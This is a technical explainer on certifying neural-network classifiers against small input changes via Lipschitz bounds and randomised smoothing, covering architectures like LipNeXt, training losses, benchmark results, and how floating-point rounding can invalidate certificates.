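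Once $L$ is known, the certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the scores that determine the prediction also determine the margin. It holds against every change within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. However, it doesn't prove that the prediction is correct. If the network misclassifies a dog as a cat by a large margin, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every image within the radius. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are certified at a stated radius.

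### Why ReLU wastes part of the bound

The simplest way to get a network with a known Lipschitz bound is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz. The network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is at most 1 at any depth. This bound is always valid, but the network's actual constant may be much smaller, and then the certified radius is smaller than it could be.

With two classes, a classifier can use a single score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value at an input is at most the distance from that input to the border between the classes, so no change to the input smaller than that value can change the prediction. This certified distance equals the true distance if the score changes at a slope of 1 all the way to the border. If the slope is 0.5, the certified distance is half the true distance.

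So the layers should preserve slope, but ReLU doesn't. A computer calculates a network's gradient backwards from the output, one layer at a time. No 1-Lipschitz layer can make the gradient longer, but many make it shorter. A ReLU layer sets the gradient's entries for inactive neurons to zero. If the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the second neuron is inactive, the gradient becomes $(3,0)$, and its length drops from 5 to 3. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation, and it adds up over many layers.

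In the two-layer ReLU network for $|x|$, for example, both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so we have to divide each by $\sqrt2$ to make the layers 1-Lipschitz. The network then computes $|x|/2$, which is half as steep as $|x|$.

Choosing different weights wouldn't help. Anil and colleagues proved that if all weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activation function treats each neuron separately and never decreases (as with ReLU), then a network whose slope is 1 almost everywhere must be linear. In their experiments, ReLU networks trained under this constraint maintained their slope by keeping most of their neurons active most of the time. A ReLU network is linear when all its neurons are active.

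GroupSort divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group, instead of cutting numbers off. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it turns $(a,b)$ into $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Sorting is nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input. But it only moves the numbers around, so the vector they form keeps its length, and so does the gradient passing back through the sort.

MaxMin can produce the absolute value at full slope:

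1. Multiply $x$ by the column $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which gives $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$.
2. Apply MaxMin, which gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$.
3. Multiply by the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which gives $|x|$.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of exactly 1.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the $\infty$-norm and doesn't carry over easily to the 2-norm, which most certificates use. Nobody knows whether a similar result holds for functions with many outputs, such as a classifier that scores many classes.

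ReLU can still work if the layer has a shortcut that adds its input to its output. One such layer, called CPL, computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b),$$

where $\theta$ is the weight matrix and $b$ a shift. With one input, $\theta=1$ and $b=0$, this is $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, again at full slope. The usual bound for a residual block would be $1+2=3$, but the true constant is 1, because the subtraction reverses the slope instead of adding to it. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

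### Keeping the weights orthogonal

The linear layers should preserve slope as well. Dividing any weight matrix by its spectral norm makes it 1-Lipschitz, but also scales every direction by the same factor, so a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1 then stretches them by 1 and 0.5. An orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W=I$, preserves all lengths. In two dimensions, these matrices are the rotations and reflections. An ordinary training step changes the weights to reduce the error, after which the matrix is generally no longer orthogonal.

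Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training objective for each weight matrix:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2 .$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. Brau and colleagues show that with the right step size, a training step on the penalty alone is the same as one step of the Björck method, a procedure for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

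In practice, only a few such steps fit between updates, and each update moves the weights away from orthogonality again, so the matrices are only approximately orthogonal. If each of 16 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the Lipschitz bound for the whole network is about 2.2, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would be invalid.

Other layers can undo the penalty too. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers and attacked it with changes of size 0.5. With the Parseval penalty, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 17.9%, slightly below the 21.0% of an ordinary network under the same attack. They explain that normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, cancelled the limit on the weights, and that nothing in the training enlarged the margins.

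A parameterisation avoids this problem because the network never uses the trained numbers directly. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $\theta$, and a fixed formula turns $\theta$ into an orthogonal $W$. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

$$A=\theta-\theta^\top,\qquad W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

Take

$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\0.5&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

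$W$ is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The formula gives an orthogonal $W$ for every square matrix $\theta$. Since $A^\top=-A$, we have $W^\top=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. The factors in $W^\top W$ commute, so they cancel to $I$. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions it leaves out the reflections and the rotation by 180 degrees.

Inverting matrices takes time. The AOL layer, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, instead divides each column of $\theta$ by a number that is large enough to be safe:

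$$W=\theta D^{-1/2},\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j\big|\theta^\top\theta\big|_{ij},$$

where all other entries of $D$ are zero. Take

$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta^\top\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $\theta^\top\theta$ add up to 2 and 3, so we divide the columns of $\theta$ by $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$, which gives a matrix $W$ with singular values 1 and 0.41. This layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks one direction by more than half. $W$ would be exactly orthogonal if the columns of $\theta$ were perpendicular. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

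Convolutions, the standard layers for images, are harder to make 1-Lipschitz. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the whole image, and the single matrix representing this operation would be enormous. Trockman and Kolter (2021) used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies and turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency. They applied the Cayley transform to each matrix and transformed the result back. The Fourier transform preserves lengths, so the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz. But every such layer requires a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

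Li and colleagues built orthogonal kernels directly, in a layer called BCOP. The layer chains together shifts along rows and columns. For example, if each pixel holds two numbers, a shift can replace every pixel's second number with that of its right-hand neighbour, with the last pixel in each row taking the first pixel's. This only rearranges the numbers, so the vector they form keeps its length, but it moves information between pixels. The network learns during training which combinations of a pixel's numbers to shift.

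The orthogonal convolutions don't form one connected set, which is an obstacle to training them. You can't gradually turn a rotation into a reflection without leaving the orthogonal matrices, and convolutions have many more such barriers. With a one-dimensional kernel of width 3 and 64 numbers per position, the set has 258 separate pieces. Training moves in small steps, so it stays in the piece where it started. Li and colleagues proved that doubling how many numbers each position has solves this for their construction, because a single piece then contains an equivalent of every convolution they could build before.

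### Training directly on orthogonal matrices

A parameterisation has to compute its formula, and the formula's derivatives, at every training step. The alternative is to start with orthogonal matrices and only make changes that keep them orthogonal. Let $G$ be the gradient of the training objective with respect to $W$. An ordinary step subtracts a multiple of $G$ from $W$, whereas this method rotates $W$ slightly:

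$$A=\tfrac12\,(W^\top G-G^\top W),\qquad W_{\text{new}}=W\exp(-\eta A).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\exp$ is the matrix exponential, $\exp(B)=I+B+\tfrac12B^2+\tfrac16B^3+\cdots$. The exponential is orthogonal because $A^\top=-A$, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal.

Calculating the exponential exactly is slow. Hu and colleagues noticed that large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. When the update is smallest, they stop at the term $\tfrac12B^2$, which changes lengths by less than one part in five million. These errors can still build up over many updates, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

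This method works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore built their network, LipNeXt, without convolutions. It moves information between pixels by shifting some of the numbers at each pixel. By default, a quarter of them move by one pixel, in equal parts up, down, left and right, and the rest stay where they are. Hu and colleagues proved that if each channel (the set of numbers in the same place at every pixel) has its own convolution that wraps around at the edges, the convolution preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or $-1$. The only length-preserving convolutions of this kind are therefore shifts, with or without a change of sign.

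One block of LipNeXt computes

$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

$X$ holds the numbers for all pixels. The block first adds $p$, a trained value for each position, because the wrap-around shift $S$ gives the network no information about a pixel's position. Then the orthogonal matrix $R$ mixes the numbers within each pixel, $S$ shifts some of them, and $R^\top$ undoes the mixing. Without the shift, $R^\top$ and $R$ would cancel. Finally, the block applies a second orthogonal matrix $M$, adds a bias $b$, and applies the activation function $\sigma$.

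The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. It is closely related to MaxMin, because rotating the pair $(a,b)$ by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. At the end of the network, LipNeXt combines the pixels in each channel by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also 1-Lipschitz. The largest version has about two billion parameters.

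### Training for a large margin

If a 1-Lipschitz network has tiny margins, its certificates are valid but practically useless. An ordinary network can increase its margins by multiplying all its scores by a constant, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, because its slope is limited. It also can't have large margins everywhere. If two images from different classes are 0.4 apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most 0.4. Training therefore involves a trade-off between larger margins on some images and larger margins on others.

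The most direct approach is the hinge loss. For a target radius $\epsilon$ it is

$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\epsilon-M\big),$$

where $M$ is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative if the network is wrong. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the loss is zero once the margin reaches 0.354. Beyond that point there is no reward for increasing it further.

Tsuzuku and colleagues instead kept the usual cross-entropy loss but, during training, added $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$ to the score of every class except the correct one. The correct class then has the highest score only if the input is certified at radius $\epsilon$. On a small network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median distance of 0.97 at which the attacks they tried succeeded against the ordinarily trained version. They also warn that if $\epsilon$ is extremely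 large, the best solution is to give every input the same scores.

Cross-entropy handles small margins poorly because it first converts the scores into probabilities, and a lead of 0.34 over a single rival class becomes only 58% to 42%. Prach and Lampert therefore divide the scores by an adjustable number, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same lead becomes 97% to 3%. With a low temperature, training does little to increase the margin once it is slightly past the target, whereas with a higher one the margin keeps growing. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

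*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, which turns certification into an extra class, written $\bot$. It means "not certified", and the network chooses it when it should abstain. If $y$ is the class with the highest score, the extra score is

$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)+\sqrt2\,L\epsilon .$$

Suppose the scores are 1.00, 0.66 and 0.10, with $L=1$. For a radius of 0.20, the extra class $\bot$ scores $0.66+0.28=0.94$, so the first class still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. For a radius of 0.25, $\bot$ scores $0.66+0.35=1.01$, and the network abstains. Both results agree with the radius of 0.24 for a margin of 0.34. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with $\bot$ included as a class. Since $\bot$ is never the correct answer, the network learns to avoid it by increasing its margins.

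The extra class also allows a guarantee that covers all inputs. No classifier with at least two classes can be certified everywhere, because some inputs always lie right next to the border. But if GloRo uses the radius $\epsilon/2$, two inputs at most $\epsilon$ apart never receive two different real classes. If they did, the point halfway between them would be within $\epsilon/2$ of both and would have to belong to both predicted classes at once. A strip of abstention at least $\epsilon$ wide therefore separates any two classes.

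Later losses are more selective about which margins they increase. EMMA requires a large radius only against the current closest rival class, and the loss used to train the BRONet network puts less weight on inputs whose margin is already well above the target.

### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz argument

All of these methods restrict the network. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, whose attention layers usually have no global Lipschitz constant. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on them, and returns the most common class.

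Let $p_A(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets the label $A$. The classifier's output may change abruptly between nearby inputs, but $p_A$ changes gradually because those inputs have largely the same noisy copies. It is Lipschitz, with a constant of about $0.4/\sigma$. Using this constant directly gives a smaller certified radius than necessary, though. Even if every noisy copy of $x$ got the label $A$, the radius would be only about $1.25\sigma$, because $p_A$ can't exceed 1.

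A change of scale removes that ceiling. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the share of the standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$, and let $\Psi^{-1}$ be its inverse. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, and it has no upper limit. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that

$$x\mapsto\Psi^{-1}\big(p_A(x)\big)\quad\text{is }\tfrac1\sigma\text{-Lipschitz},$$

whatever the original classifier is.

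A classifier with a flat border shows where the $1/\sigma$ comes from. Suppose it answers $A$ on one side of a plane, and $x$ is on that side, at distance $d$ from the plane. A noisy copy of $x$ stays on the same side with probability $p_A = \Psi(d/\sigma)$. The transformed vote share $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$ is therefore $d/\sigma$, which falls by exactly $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance as $x$ moves towards the plane. No other shape of border makes it change faster.

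The rest is the certificate from the start of this section. Each transformed score is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz on its own, so the divisor is $2L=2/\sigma$. If $A$ is the winner and $B$ the runner-up, the radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found this radius in 2019, and Brau and colleagues derive it from the Lipschitz property in this way. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it makes the image harder to recognise, so the vote becomes closer.

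Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample, and the guarantee depends on the sample size. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all get the label $A$. Then, with 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of about $2.5\sigma$. If 100,000 copies all get the label $A$, the radius rises only to about $3.8\sigma$, although this takes a hundred times more computing.

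### Costs and guarantees

| Defence | What it needs | Work per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network | special layers and training for margin | one run of the network | certain |
| Randomised smoothing | a classifier that copes with noise | thousands to tens of thousands of runs | holds with high probability |
| Formal verification | access to the network's weights | solving a large optimisation problem | certain, if it finds a proof |
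| Adversarial training | attacks on the network during training | one run of the network | none |

The guarantees in the table assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't provide. For randomised smoothing, Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which they still consider too high for security applications. They add that the method needs so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. A 1-Lipschitz network takes little computation to run, but all the difficulty is in designing and training it.

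Formal verification checks an existing network without making it more robust. A verifier expresses the network's calculations and the allowed input changes as a system of constraints. For ReLU networks, deciding every case correctly is NP-complete, so verifiers for larger networks solve a simplified problem and sometimes return no answer.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence that comes without a proof of robustness. At each training step, an attack searches for the small change to the image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. The search may miss the most harmful change, in which case the network trains on a less harmful one. The only way to evaluate the finished network is to attack it, and a stronger attack may succeed where earlier ones failed.

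An adversarially trained network isn't necessarily less robust than a certified one. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny, which makes the classifier easy to fool.

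## How strong are Lipschitz-certified networks, and where do their guarantees stop?

Researchers usually compare Lipschitz-certified networks at a 2-norm radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The radius is written as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files store brightness in levels of 1/255.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Any of these changes to such an image has a length of 36/255:

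- One number changes by 36 levels.
- 1,296 of the numbers (42%) change by one level each, since $\sqrt{1296}=36$.
- All 3,072 numbers change by 0.65 of a level, which is too fine for an ordinary image file to store.

Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel color image, an L2 radius of 36/255 changes each color value by less than a tenth of one of its 256 brightness levels. A radius of 1 changes each value by 0.66 of a level, about as much as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. A person would hardly notice any of these changes.

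### Current results

The best results for Lipschitz-certified networks so far come from LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues built from orthogonal matrices and shifts. They tested it on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100), Tiny-ImageNet (200) and ImageNet (1,000).

Randomised smoothing is the main competitor to Lipschitz networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names the two as the strongest approaches to certification in the 2-norm. The best smoothing results on ImageNet in the table below come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. Because the denoiser makes mistakes, the classifier is also trained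 on noise chosen to make those mistakes as harmful as possible. For CIFAR-10, the table uses SmoothAdv, an older smoothing method that the same paper lists for comparison, because it does better at small radii.

Papers on smoothing report results at different radii from those in the table, such as 0.25 and 0.5. A certificate for one radius also covers every smaller radius, so these results give a minimum certified accuracy at the table's radii. Each cell shows certified robust accuracy, followed in brackets by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right.

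| Images | Radius | LipNeXt | Best earlier Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.7% (92.7%) | BRONet: 78.3% (87.2%) | at least 74.9% (84.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 55.8% (92.7%) | BRONet: 54.5% (87.2%) | at least 63.4% (80.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 55.2% (63.6%) | BRONet: 49.1% (61.6%) | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.0% (45.5%) | BRONet: 29.0% (41.2%) | – |
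| ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% (57.0%) | BRONet: 40.7% (52.3%) | at least 74% (79%) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% (41.0%) | LiResNet: 14.2% (18.8%) | 64% (79%) |

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 52.4% at radius 1 for an earlier version of the same approach, still more than twice LipNeXt's figure. On CIFAR-10, smoothing leads at 108/255, but it is unclear from the results which is better at 36/255.

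This lead requires a lot of computing time. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, standard smoothing took Sun and colleagues about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a fast graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 test images would take 39 hours.

LipNeXt's lead over earlier Lipschitz networks depends partly on whether those networks were trained with generated images. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of about 3 points on ImageNet at radius 36/255, which is LipNeXt's lead over a BRONet trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt, although it has 86 million parameters and LipNeXt has two billion. A LipNeXt with one billion parameters scores 40.3%, slightly less than that BRONet. LipNeXt might also improve with generated images, but its ImageNet results come from training without them. Its lead is clearer at radius 1.

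### Why 74% and 82% are not comparable

Adversarial training, the best-known defence without a proof, reaches 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, cited by Brau and colleagues). This figure isn't directly comparable to LipNeXt's 81.7% because the two numbers measure different things.

The two results use different norms. Bartoldson and colleagues used the $\infty$-norm and allowed every number in the image to change by up to 8/255 at once. Such a change can be as long as 1.74 in the 2-norm, about twelve times the radius of 36/255. But their limit rules out changing a single number by 36/255, which the 2-norm radius allows, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

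The 74% also rests on different evidence from the 81.7%, since it was measured under attack and a better attack could lower it, while a tighter proof could raise the certified 81.7%. For the same network and the same set of input changes, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports both certification and attack results for one small CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.141 in the 2-norm. The Lipschitz bound certified 46.1% of the network's predictions, whether or not they were correct. Attacks changed at least 33.4%. For the remaining 20.5%, it is unknown whether a successful attack exists.

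### Why certified networks are less accurate

LipNeXt gets at most 57% of unaltered ImageNet photographs right, while the smoothed classifier gets 79%. A limit on the slope might prevent a network from drawing complicated borders between classes.

Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz networks are not inherently less accurate. Dividing an accurate classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, though its certified radii do not grow. In their view, accuracy falls when networks are trained for larger margins, and the loss function determines by how much.

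On ImageNet, training for a larger radius lowered clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt twice, each time with a target radius 1.5 times the test radius. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the version for radius 36/255 and 41.0% for the version for radius 1. The architecture is the same, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings. The noise level $\sigma$ has a similar effect in randomised smoothing. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Sun and colleagues, a smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ had a clean accuracy of 86.6% but certified nothing at radius 1. With $\sigma=1$, clean accuracy fell to 48.0%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose to 19.3%.

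Their own method uses a second network to choose $\sigma$ for each image. The certificate remains valid as long as that choice provably stays the same throughout the certified radius. This reduces the trade-off but takes about 60% more computing time.

The loss is only part of the explanation, though. Rescaling proves that an accurate 1-Lipschitz function exists, but a particular architecture may be unable to represent it, or training may fail to find it. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, its clean accuracy on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. The smaller network was therefore limited by its capacity, not only by a trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy.

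Increasing a network's capacity can lower its certified accuracy when there is too little training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, doubling LipNeXt's width raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to robust overfitting, in which robustness learned on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. Adding diffusion-generated images to the wider network's training data raised its certified accuracy to 54.9% and its clean accuracy to 88.2%.

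Prach and Lampert (2025) found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, 20 more points would take 16 times as much data. Brau and colleagues, who cite these measurements, conclude that extra data helps but probably can't be scaled up indefinitely. Adversarial training has a similar problem. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74%, and estimated that reaching a plateau near 90% would take around $10^{30}$, up to a billion times as many.

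### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate doesn't make a prediction correct, and certified mistakes are common. One of the networks that Murray tested sorts simulated particle collisions into two types. It was right on 71.9% of the test cases and had certificates for 82.9%, but only 62.7% were both right and certified. So about one case in five had a certificate for a wrong prediction. Certifying that a prediction is correct would require already knowing the right answer. According to Brau and colleagues, no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

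The guarantee also stops at the stated radius, and many harmless changes lie outside it. Brightening every number in a CIFAR-10 image by one level makes no visible difference, but it moves the image by 0.22, which is more than 36/255 (about 0.14). Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it by one pixel usually moves it much further, because almost every number changes. The network may well handle all of these changes correctly, but a certificate for 36/255 is no evidence that it does. The certificate also doesn't protect against someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or photographs the sign from an unusual angle.

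Converting a certificate to another norm often weakens it. A 2-norm radius $r$ for an image with $n$ numbers guarantees an $\infty$-norm radius of only $r/\sqrt n$. For CIFAR-10, a 2-norm radius of 36/255 gives the 0.65 of a level mentioned earlier. Covering the 8 levels used in tests of adversarial training would require a 2-norm radius of 1.74.

Text needs a different distance. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025), who bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. One run of the network can then certify that its prediction won't change within a certain number of edits. Edit distance doesn't track meaning either, since a paraphrase can take many edits and a single word changed can reverse what a sentence means.

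Lipschitz methods also lag behind on transformers, which randomised smoothing can already certify. Sun and colleagues smoothed transformer classifiers with 87 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and 305 million on ImageNet.

### From the proof to the program

The certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can introduce errors both when a program computes the Lipschitz constant and when it runs the network.

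The power method can underestimate a layer's spectral norm, which makes the certified radius too large. The errors compound across layers, so if the estimate for each of 16 layers is 1% too low, the product of the estimates is 15% too low and the radius is 17% too large.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with $A_0=W$ and repeatedly computes $A_k=A_{k-1}^\top A_{k-1}$. Each step squares the spectral norm, so after $k$ steps

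$$\|W\|_2=\|A_k\|_2^{1/2^k}\le\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k},$$

where the norm on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves a second unchanged, the true norm is 2. The bound starts at 2.236, and falls to 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two. If one stops early, the certified radius is smaller than necessary but still valid.

Bugs in certification software can have much worse effects. Tobler and colleagues (2025) wrote a certifier and used a proof checker to prove its code correct. In the process, they found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, the method with the extra "not certified" class. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the GloRo code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even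 larger share of the images.

The certifier by Tobler and colleagues avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions. But its guarantee assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic, which real networks don't. Murray therefore asked whether rounding inside the network could make such certificates false. Lipschitz certificates are usually too cautious, which leaves some room for error and might keep them true despite rounding. Three experiments tested this on networks for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, all running in float32, a common number format with about seven significant digits.

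1. Murray searched for pairs of inputs very close to the border between two classes. Every network had false certificates, but only at tiny radii, between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$.
2. The second search looked at real test images and the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and considered only altered images that an ordinary image file can store. It found no false certificates.
3. Murray then took the role of an attacker who controls the network's weights. This time the search found false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

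The attack in the third experiment exploits the wider gaps between large float32 numbers. Near a million, neighbouring numbers differ by 1/16, so adding 1,000,000 to a score of 0.34 and then subtracting it again gives 0.3125. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because they only involve added constants. In float32 they make the rounding errors about a million times larger.

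The alteration lowered the digit network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on the clothing network and 370 on the CIFAR-10 network, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates. These counts are minimums because the search may have missed some.

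A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the network as it really runs isn't Lipschitz at all. Murray's repair keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. Let $m$ be the computed gap between the winner's score and a rival's, and $K$ the Lipschitz constant of that gap in exact arithmetic. The prediction gets a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every rival,

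$$m-K\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0.$$

The first allowance, $E_{\text{centre}}$, bounds the rounding error at the input itself, and the second, $E_{\text{ball}}$, bounds it at every other input within the radius. To calculate them, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer, works out how much each layer can amplify the errors so far, and adds the layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

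For most of the networks, the rounding allowance has little effect. The share of digits both classified correctly and certified fell from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, because CIFAR-10 images are much longer as vectors, relative to the certified radius, which makes the rounding allowance large compared with $K\varepsilon$. The size of the network doesn't explain the drop, since a network with the same architecture for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point. Before releasing a network, its developers can reduce the allowance by also running it in a more precise format and measuring the actual rounding error. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

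The repaired check rejected every false certificate from the three experiments. Murray verified the mathematics with a proof checker, but not the Python program that carries it out.

This repair doesn't yet cover LipNeXt. Murray's certifier handles only ordinary dense layers with ReLU, and LipNeXt's final pooling step takes square roots, which add rounding errors the method doesn't count. Hu and colleagues also trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that the network's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Murray's certifier rejects any layer whose number of inputs, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is 1 or more. That limit is 256 inputs in bfloat16 and about 17 million in float32. The largest LipNeXt has layers with 5,792 inputs, too many for bfloat16.

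## Does a small Lipschitz constant keep gradient-based attributions stable?

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't keep gradient-based attributions stable. It limits the size of the gradient, but a saliency map is stable only if there is a limit on how fast the gradient changes from one input to the next. A network's gradient can be small everywhere and still change direction abruptly, even well inside the radius within which the prediction is certified not to change.

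### The same limit at every distance

If a model has the Lipschitz constant $L$ in the 2-norm, its gradient is never longer than $L$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the triangle inequality then gives

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\|_2\le\|\nabla f(x)\|_2+\|\nabla f(x')\|_2\le 2L .$$

Saliency maps use the absolute values of the derivatives, so two of them can't point in opposite directions, and the limit on the difference between them drops slightly to $\sqrt2\,L$.

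This limit on the change in the saliency map does not depend on the distance between the inputs. It is the same for two different photographs as for two copies of one photograph that differ by a single brightness level in a single pixel. The limit on the change in the model's output, by contrast, halves when the distance halves.

The saliency map can change that much over a tiny distance. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and $\min(x_1,x_2)$ both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their saliency maps flip at the kink where $x_1=x_2$. Certified networks that use MaxMin compute many such maxima.

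| | At $(0.501,\,0.499)$ | At $(0.499,\,0.501)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Saliency | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ | $(0.501,0)$ | $(0,0.501)$ |

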